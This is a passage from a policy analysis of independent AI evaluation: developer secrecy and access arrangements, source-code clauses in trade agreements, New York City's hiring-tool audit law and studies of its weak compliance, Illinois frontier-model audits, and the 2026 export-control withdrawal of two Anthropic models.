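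The audit provisions don't assign anyone to settle disputes over what is reasonably necessary. However, the audit report must describe the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. An auditor who asked for test records and did not get them should say so there.

### Why developers want secrecy

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Söderlund explains that AI developers rely on this protection because their systems often fit poorly under patent and copyright law. The protection can last forever, but it ends if the secret leaks, since a court can punish whoever leaked a training method but cannot make the method secret again.

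This is a strong argument against publishing code, but a weaker one against showing it to a regulator. The EU's trade secrets directive allows laws that make companies disclose secrets to public authorities, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires those authorities to keep them confidential. Söderlund also cites research on companies that used secrecy to hide unrepresentative data, programming faults and unauthorised data collection. Only an independent inspection can show whether a developer is protecting an invention or hiding a fault.

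Theft of the weights is a more serious danger than disclosure of a training method, because the thief gets a finished model that a competitor who knew only the method would still have to build. The thief can train away the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. At two bytes per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

Developers of decision systems worry more that disclosure would let people game them. Someone who knew every weight in an applicant-ranking model could add the words it rewards to a résumé, and someone who knew a fraud detector's weights could disguise a false claim. This objection is stronger when the input is easy to change, like the wording of a résumé, than when it is hard to fake, like ten years of tax records. For frontier models, the equivalent worry is misuse, since the details of a safety classifier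 would help an attacker get past it.

Privacy can be a reason for secrecy even when disclosure would not harm the developer. Training data may contain the records of thousands of applicants, who never agreed to let an evaluator read them.

### Ways to limit the risk

Gaming, misuse and imitation become problems only if information spreads beyond the evaluator. Several arrangements can reduce the risk of it spreading, but each makes the evaluator's work harder.

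| Arrangement | What it protects | What it costs the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Review on the developer's premises | Code, data and weights, by keeping every copy in the building | Travel, limited hours, and less privacy from the developer |
| Limits on notes and copying | Code short enough to photograph or write down | Evidence to support a disputed finding |
| Confidentiality duties | Secrets and personal data that the evaluator has to see | Freedom to warn others or consult colleagues |
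| Secure research interface | Weights and raw data, which stay on the developer's servers | Any test that the interface does not support |
| Staged access | The most sensitive material, unless earlier stages fail | Time, and the element of surprise |
| Tests inside a sealed part of a computer | The weights from the evaluator, and the questions from the developer | The chance to follow up an odd result at once |

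#### On-premise review and copying

In American software cases, protective orders often put the source code on a computer with no network connection, in the office of the developer's lawyers. The other side's experts can read and search it there, and ask for short passages on paper. Reading the code is slow. The maker of TrueAllele, which has about 170,000 lines of code, told the New Jersey court that reviewing all of them at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. An evaluator should therefore ask to run the program as well as read it.

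The Illinois Act lets a developer require on-site review and limit the auditor's ability to take notes or to copy, keep or remove materials. A developer that used all these powers could leave the auditor with a signed report and no working papers. If the developer later disputed a finding, the auditor could not go back to the evidence. One solution is for the developer to store the auditor's notes and copies in a sealed file that the auditor or a court can reopen.

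#### Confidentiality

A confidentiality duty lets an evaluator see secrets without ending their legal protection, but other people affected by a fault may not hear of it. The order in the New York DNA case initially barred the defence from telling other defendants what its expert had found in the code. A better agreement would let the evaluator report serious faults to a regulator immediately, and to the people affected after a fixed period.

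The European Commission's new rules include another model for when a developer facing a fine wants to see the evidence in the Commission's file, which may include another company's secrets. The Commission can show unredacted documents to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not pass them on to the developer that hired them. A court could use the same method to let an applicant's expert study a ranker without showing the applicant the code.

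#### Research interfaces

A secure research interface lets an evaluator send programs to the developer's servers and get the results back. The EU's Digital Services Act provides for this kind of access to data from very large online platforms, but only for vetted researchers. It does not cover an employer's software for ranking job applicants.

The interface can also limit how much data leaves the servers. This helps protect large models because they are much bigger than the test results evaluators need to take out. At a limit of 100 megabytes a day, copying an 800-gigabyte model would take about 22 years. Even with the weights compressed to a quarter of their size, it would take more than five years. The same limit hardly protects source code, because the whole program for a simple ranker might take up less than one megabyte.

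Evaluators who work on a developer's machines also depend on the developer to preserve their work. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times told a court that OpenAI engineers had erased programs and search results belonging to publishers' experts, who were inspecting OpenAI's training data on a machine the company supplied. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders. It blamed a settings change the publishers had requested. Evaluators should insist on keeping an encrypted backup of their own programs and results.

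#### Staged access

Under Article 74, the authority has to work through documents, data and tests before it can ask for the source code. If each stage takes six weeks, the authority reaches the code after 18 weeks. That may be acceptable for a ranker that an employer will use for years, but it would be too slow for a frontier model such as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic replaced after ten weeks. For such models, the parties should agree on the stages and deadlines before release.

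#### Testing without taking a copy

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It lets an evaluator test a model without seeing the weights, and without showing the developer the questions:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test program and on what results may leave the enclave.
2. The processor loads the program and issues a signed digital fingerprint of it, which both sides check.
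3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

Running a jointly approved program inside a secure enclave suits a classified hacking benchmark, where both the questions and the model are sensitive. It works much less well for open-ended investigation, because an evaluator who gets a strange answer cannot examine the cause until both sides approve another program. Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have broken some enclaves. The program should record a fingerprint of the weights so that the evaluator can later check whether the released model is the one that was tested.

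### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Existing trade agreements may limit a government's ability to create new rights of access to source code. Since 2018, several agreements have restricted governments' power to demand the source code of foreign-owned software. These restrictions are meant to stop forced technology transfer, in which a country makes foreign companies reveal their technology before they can do business there. China is the usual example. *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Fact Sheet*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative, lists protection against forced disclosure of source code and algorithms among that agreement's benefits.

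#### The North American and EU–UK clauses

Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) bars each country from requiring people or companies from the other two to hand over or give access to their software's source code or "an algorithm expressed in that source code". The ban applies when access is "a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of the software or of products containing it. The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* page.

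The exception lets a regulator or court require a company to preserve its code and provide it "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The company does not lose its trade secret by complying. The exception covers the discovery orders and subpoenas described above. The agreement's digital rules also exempt government procurement, as ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) notes, so a public agency can still make access a term of its contract.

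Article 207 of the EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement has a broader ban, because it is not limited to access as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use. It does not affect:

- requirements by courts and administrative tribunals
- requirements by competition authorities to prevent or remedy a distortion of competition
- requirements by regulators under laws on "the protection of public safety with regard to users online"
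- access that a company grants commercially, for example in a public contract
- the enforcement of intellectual property rights.

A British court could therefore order a German developer to disclose the applicant ranker's code. A British equality regulator that wanted the code without going to court would be in a weaker position, because discrimination in hiring is not obviously a matter of online public safety. The regulator would probably have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, which also apply to certification procedures.

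#### Routine testing before deployment

Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits*, argues that such exceptions were written for investigations after something has gone wrong. A regulator can ask one company for code because it suspects a breach. A law that made every developer submit code for an audit or certificate before sale would break the promise, because it would be a general requirement rather than a specific investigation. The exceptions also cover only public bodies, not the private auditors, academics and journalists who do much of the testing.

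Such a law might still qualify under a trade agreement's general exceptions for measures in the public interest, but the government would have to prove that it does. Irion thinks relying on these exceptions is risky while countries have no agreed standards for checking algorithms.

The wording of USMCA supports part of this argument. Article 19.16 bans making access to code a condition for sale, which rules out requiring access before a product can go on sale. But the exception covers a specific "inspection" or "examination", and neither word implies that the regulator suspects anything. A regulator who examined one named ranker before its launch could plausibly rely on this exception, but a law that sent every ranker's code to a private auditor would be harder to justify under it.

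Irion argues more broadly that the clauses also protect APIs against compulsory access, since programmers write these in source code too. This would threaten even black-box testing, but the argument is weaker because an evaluator who submits résumés and receives scores uses the interface without seeing any of its code.

None of the agreements that Irion examined defines source code. Irion reads the term as covering computer-generated programs as well as those written by people. Model weights are harder to include because they are numbers rather than a program. If the clauses don't cover weights, a government could still demand those of a trained ranker. Most of the tests that matter for a trained system, such as measuring its impact ratio, would also be unaffected.

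#### How trade commitments affected the AI Act

Trade commitments can change a law even when no country brings a dispute. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, a report by the news site Euractiv, describes internal European Commission documents that Irion obtained through a freedom of information request. The documents show that a digital trade agreement was the basis for restricting public authorities' and external auditors' access to source code under the AI Act. *Digital Trade Agreements*, a paper for the campaign group European Digital Rights (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2025), adds that negotiators reportedly scaled back their plans after a warning from the Commission's trade department.

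The drafts are consistent with this account. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, a national authority could get source code by reasoned request if it needed the code to assess conformity. The final Act added the condition that tests and documents must have proved insufficient. The proposal also gave notified bodies a similar right to source code, which the final Annex VII replaced with access to the trained model as a last resort. But developers had their own reasons to want tighter conditions, so legislators might have changed the text even without a trade agreement.

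Limited access to source code matters more for systems of hand-written rules, whose code determines their decisions, than for trained systems. A notified body learns more about a trained ranker, for example, from its parameters than from its code.

#### Whether the exceptions are enough

Supporters of the clauses point out that some governments abuse product approval to extract foreign technology. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, counts the protection of source code and algorithms among the most important commitments in USMCA's digital chapter. On this view, the exceptions are sufficient because a regulator with a reason to look can get the code, a court can order its disclosure, and a public buyer can negotiate for it. Evaluators can also test outputs without seeing the code.

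That defence works for investigating a known fault but not for finding one that nobody suspects, such as the hidden function in New York's DNA software, which an expert discovered only by reading the program.

The general exceptions are a poor fallback. Domínguez de Olazábal cites a review that found governments had succeeded in only 2 of 48 attempts to use such exceptions under two World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements. The figure somewhat overstates the risk because it counts only measures that another country challenged. Still, a legislator could reasonably prefer a draft audit law that would never need the exception over one that might.

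The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) raises a problem of timing, since nobody yet knows what effective auditing of complex AI systems will look like or how much developers will have to disclose. A legislature can amend an audit law in a year, but changing a treaty requires the other countries to agree.

#### Changes since 2023

The United States used to be one of the main supporters of these clauses. In October 2023, the US Trade Representative withdrew support for rules on source code and data flows in the WTO's electronic commerce talks, to leave room for domestic debate about regulating technology companies. The text that negotiators published in July 2024 contains no source-code clause. The withdrawal did not alter USMCA, which was already in force.

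Individual trade deals, by contrast, have limited governments' access to source code. The EU has negotiated its first stand-alone digital trade agreements, with Singapore and South Korea. Domínguez de Olazábal objects to the Singapore agreement's condition that access to source code be "proportionate and targeted", which she argues companies could use to resist routine checks. The text of the EU's agreement with India came out in February 2026. Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance* warns that the agreement's broad ban on requiring access to source code, with its largely reactive exceptions, could leave Indian regulators without the power to audit algorithms before harm occurs. The United States returned to the subject in its October 2025 agreement with Malaysia, in which Malaysia promises not to make access to source code a condition of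 doing business there.

USMCA came up for its scheduled joint review in 2026, and ITIF urged the three governments to keep and strengthen the digital rules. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), from the trade compliance association ICPA, recorded no legally effective change to those rules as of 18 October. If the governments reopen Article 19.16, they could settle much of the argument by extending its exception to cover assessments before sale and independent auditors who work under a regulator's confidentiality rules.

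## Publishing the results, acting on them and enforcing the duty

An evaluator with full access may prove that a system is faulty and still have no power to stop its use. The deployer, the developer or, under a few laws, a regulator decides whether to withdraw it.

### Acting on a test result

After a test, someone has to decide whether to deploy, change, delay or withdraw the system. The employer's plan for the applicant ranker ruled out deployment if the miss rate was more than five percentage points higher for suitable women than for suitable men. If the measured gap is nine points, give or take two, the employer has to change the ranker or abandon it. If the measured gap is four points, give or take six, the true gap could be above or below the limit, so the employer should wait and collect more data.

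After a developer changes a ranker, it needs the whole set of tests again. If the developer removes the penalty on the word "women's", the retrained ranker may penalize career gaps instead. The new tests should use fresh applications, because adjusting a model until it passes a particular test in effect trains it on that test.

Fixing the software doesn't help applicants who have already been rejected. If the ranker has been counting "2019–2023" as one year of experience, the employer should also rescore everyone who wrote dates that way and reconsider those who would have reached the top 100.

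#### Monitoring

The assessment of the fraud detector predicted that the agency would suspend payments to no more than 70 honest claimants per 10,000 claims. If the agency handles 10,000 claims a month, chance alone will move the count by about eight either way (the square root of 70), so 78 in one month is no cause for alarm. A count of 95 exceeds the prediction by about three times that margin, and the agency should stop suspending payments until it finds the cause. The agency has to investigate every suspended claim to get this count, because counting appeals would miss the many people who wrongly lose a payment and never appeal.

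M-25-21 requires federal agencies to keep testing high-impact AI while they use it, and to have people review it periodically, where feasible. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, developers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days. A deployer with reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or rights must suspend its use and tell the developer.

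#### When to test again

Some rules require retesting on a schedule, and others require it after a specific event. New York City requires a new audit of hiring tools every year. The EU requires a new conformity assessment when a developer substantially modifies a high-risk system. Illinois combines the two approaches for frontier developers, requiring a yearly audit and, as Cooley notes, a new transparency report before the release of a substantially modified model. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. At that pace, a developer would release about five models between yearly audits.

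An evaluation plan needs to require tests both on a fixed schedule and after software changes. If tests are only yearly, a change the vendor makes the day after one can go untested for almost a year. Testing only after software changes will miss changes in the applicants, such as when a recession brings in thousands of people with gaps in their employment.

### Who can stop a system

| Rule | Who can stop the system | Maximum penalty |
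|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | The agency that uses it | No fine |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities, which can order withdrawal or recall | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission, which can order the same | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | The developer; the attorney general can sue for penalties | $1 million for a first violation, and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois |
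| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer; city lawyers can ask a court to enforce the law | $500 for a first violation, then $1,500 each |

The European authorities have the strongest powers. Under the Act as adopted, they can act even against a high-risk system that meets every requirement if it still endangers people's health, safety or rights. Enforcement is weakest for federal agencies. An agency must stop using its own system if it finds it non-compliant, but it faces no fine for ignoring non-compliance, and its chief AI officer can waive requirements.

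The three state laws penalize developers that breach their duties, but none requires a state official to approve a model before release. Illinois comes closest to doing so. According to DLA Piper, a covered developer may not operate a frontier model there without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. This resembles company registration, because the state doesn't judge whether the model is safe.

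Fixed penalties also matter less to larger companies. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the $3 million maximum in Illinois is less than three hours of revenue. The European maximum of 3 per cent of yearly revenue would be $300 million.

### New York City's mandatory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best available test of a compulsory audit, because researchers have had more than three years to study it in operation. The city council passed it in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023.

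#### What employers must commission and publish

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. The auditor must also state how many people the calculations left out because their sex or race was unknown, and may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

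The employer must post a summary on the employment section of its website before using the tool, and keep it there for at least six months after the last use. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the numbers of applicants and the ratios. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, which it can do with a statement on the same website. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

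The law covers a tool only if it serves to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules limit this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40 per cent and two other criteria 30 per cent each therefore needs an audit, but one that uses the same tool and gives all three equal weight does not.

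The applicant ranker is covered because the ranking alone eliminates 1,900 people. But the required calculation could hide the gap between men and women in the top 100. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The ranker put 62 of 1,000 men and 38 of 1,000 women in the top 100, a ratio of 0.61. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, about 547 men and 453 women will score above the median, a ratio of 0.83. The employer could publish the 0.83, which is above four-fifths, even though recruiters read only the top 100.

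The law does not require a good result. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.30 has complied and can keep using the tool, although rejected candidates can still sue under discrimination law.

#### The study of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list made up largely of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, they found audit reports from 14 and notices from 12.

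The lack of posted audits doesn't show that 95 per cent of these employers broke the law. An employer without one might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have an audit that it hasn't made public. Outsiders can't tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When the researchers had the employers contacted by email, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. Two sent audits that the students had missed.

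The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and practice may differ in warehouses and shops.

#### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and November 2024. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had one. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection.

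They found at least one impact ratio below 0.80 in 53 per cent of the audits. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386, but they counted individual ratios, whereas the later study counted audits with at least one low ratio. If ratios were independent and fell below 0.80 at the earlier study's rate, about 38 per cent of audits with 20 ratios would contain a low one. The later study also covered many more audits.

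Missing data make even the good results uncertain. Of the audits, 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change a group's selection rate:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.90, and that 250 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 250 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would fall from 27 to 21.6 per cent and the ratio to 0.72. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.39. Under this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the published ratios could really be below 0.80. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent. The second assumption is more realistic,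 but it still leaves many favourable audit results in doubt.

Some audits reveal almost nothing about the tool. One used scores from a random-number generator as its test data. Several employers pooled their data with those of other customers of the same vendor, as the rules allow, without stating how much was their own. Some employers posted each new audit at the old web address, which erased the previous year's. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

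#### The auditors' account

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the aim of the law but did not think the law worked well.

The auditors' most common practical problem was getting data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor often holds the records and has no duty to hand them over. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city does not allow. One client had no data on sex, so it assumed that half its applicants were women, as in the general population.

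The auditors also had a lot of freedom. One told Groves and colleagues that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick the records that would give "stellar results". Cen and Alur note that the rules let an employer leave out particular periods as long as it discloses the choice. Some early audits came from another department of the same company, on the assumption that this was independent enough.

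According to Wright and colleagues, several of the auditors interviewed had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Interviews with 17 people can't show how common this practice was, but it would help explain why the audits in the first study looked so good.

#### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the department that enforces the law.

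The 17 possible violations are unproven, but the gap between one and 17 is too large for borderline cases to explain. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. According to DLA Piper, they were also checking audits that companies had posted, a method that can't catch an employer that posted nothing.

#### Why so few employers published an audit

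The first cause is the narrow definition. People familiar with the drafting told Groves and colleagues that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it. Civil-society groups asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", predicting that employers would use them to avoid the law, but industry asked to keep them, and the city did. A wider definition such as Colorado's, which covers systems that affect the outcome by ranking people, would include many of the tools that New York's leaves out.

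A wider definition would not solve the problem of employers' discretion. Each employer decides how much weight a score carries and doesn't have to tell anyone. The 23 employers that told researchers the law did not apply may all have been right. The city could require every employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement of what the software does and, if it claims an exemption, why. Federal agencies already have to explain in writing any decision that a listed use is not high-impact.

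Employers also have an incentive not to publish their audits. No result forces an employer to repair or abandon a tool, so an audit protects applicants only if publicity, a lawsuit or a regulator pushes the employer to act. A published ratio of 0.65 gives a rejected applicant's lawyer a starting point, whereas an employer that publishes nothing risks at most $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' estimate, and probably much less. It is unclear whether the city would count violations by tool, by applicant or by job posting. The remedy is to make the consequences of not publishing worse than those of publishing a bad result, for example by letting a court treat a missing audit as evidence against the employer. Legislators could also require an employer with a low ratio to investigate the cause and either justify the tool or stop using it.

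Finally, the city waited for complaints about something applicants can rarely see. An applicant ranked 900th gets the same rejection letter as every other rejected applicant, and is unlikely to know that a ranker exists, let alone that its audit is missing. The misdirected calls made this worse, but handling every call correctly would not have solved it. The city needs to choose employers at random and ask what software they use.

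Nobody knows how many employers use a tool that the law covers, so the contribution of each cause cannot be measured. The employers' replies suggest that audits are missing mainly because of the law's scope and the discretion it gives employers. With weak enforcement, employers could claim exemptions too freely without risk.

#### What the city has done in 2026

In response to the Comptroller, the department agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations would help most, because they show how much a score affects decisions in practice.

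The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning that the law firm WilmerHale sent to clients in November, describes a larger budget and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a focus on algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Levine attended the city council's first citywide hearing on AI, in October, shortly after giving a speech that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

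Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. WilmerHale reports that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but it describes this power when discussing the city's consumer protection law. If the power extends to hiring tools, the department could find out which employers use them without waiting for a complaint. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025. A first penalty against an employer that had posted nothing would be better evidence that enforcement had changed than a larger budget would be.

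### What the public and the state receive in Illinois

Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois rule avoids a problem in New York City, where a company can be exempt because of how it describes its own use of a tool. But it raises the question of who can read the parts the developer redacts.

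| Document | What the public gets | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit report | A summary and a redacted copy | The redacted copy |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | The published report | The published report |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Nothing automatically | Summaries, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Nothing automatically | A report within 72 hours |

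The developer may redact material where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. DLA Piper notes that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the full report. The attorney general and the emergency management agency therefore read the same version as the public.

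The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The attorney general could probably obtain it in an investigation or lawsuit, but would first need grounds for suspicion, and the best evidence might be in the redacted passages. For example, if the auditor found that staff had skipped a required test of the security around the model weights, the developer could cite cybersecurity to remove the finding and note only that it had removed "security details". Legislators could close this gap by requiring that the full report go to a few state officials with a duty of confidentiality.

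A justified redaction removes details that would help an attacker or a competitor but keeps the finding. A report on a jailbreak can omit the wording that defeated the safeguards and still disclose that testers found one, in which version, how serious it was and whether the developer has fixed it. For the virology test in a developer's framework, the report can omit the questions but include the score, the threshold and the number of attempts. Leaving out the auditor's verdict is suspicious, because whether the developer complied rarely needs to be kept secret.

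Even a full report might have limited effect. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and people harmed by a violation cannot sue under it. Cooley warns developers that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. Developers therefore have the same reason as New York employers to want a vague report, although they can't lawfully avoid having a report.

California has so far approached audits by regulating the auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). He also asked a group of experts whether to place evaluators inside the leading developers and whether to define an adequate audit. New York City's auditors had to invent much of their own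 practice, which suggests that it is worth defining an adequate audit before making audits compulsory.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US government took its most forceful action against a frontier model under export controls, not a testing law. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump's order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used those controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare.

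Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad or, in some cases, shares them with foreign nationals in the United States. This gives officials great leverage over developers with customers around the world. The penalties are much heavier than those in the state AI laws. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. The act also exempts the department's decisions from the usual public notice requirements and the usual form of court review.

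The Lawfare analysis and the Center for American Progress both describe the result as a licensing system in practice. Wilson Sonsini instead sees a preference for voluntary engagement with companies in the June order. The withdrawal relied on a separate power that long predated the order.

The withdrawal and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 both support the critics, but two cases in one summer are weak evidence that the system will last. The clearest test would be a developer declining to take part and releasing a model above the order's threshold without consequences, but companies have little reason to try this.

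If it is a licensing system, it lacks most of the safeguards that make licensing tolerable. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the standard, knows how long a decision should take, gets reasons for a refusal and can appeal. The government had not published its testing framework by September. Supporters can fairly reply that officials may need to act on a dangerous model within days, and that Illinois's yearly audits and after-the-fact penalties would be far too slow. An emergency power could meet both concerns if officials had to give the developer their reasons at once and a court could review the order within a few weeks.

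Deployers have the more immediate problem of suddenly losing a model they depend on. The withdrawal lasted 19 days, and an agency whose fraud detector used one of those models would have had to stop using the detector or switch to another model immediately. A different model would make different mistakes, so the original test results would no longer apply. An agency that depends on a frontier model should test a substitute in advance and choose which decisions staff will make by hand if neither model is available.
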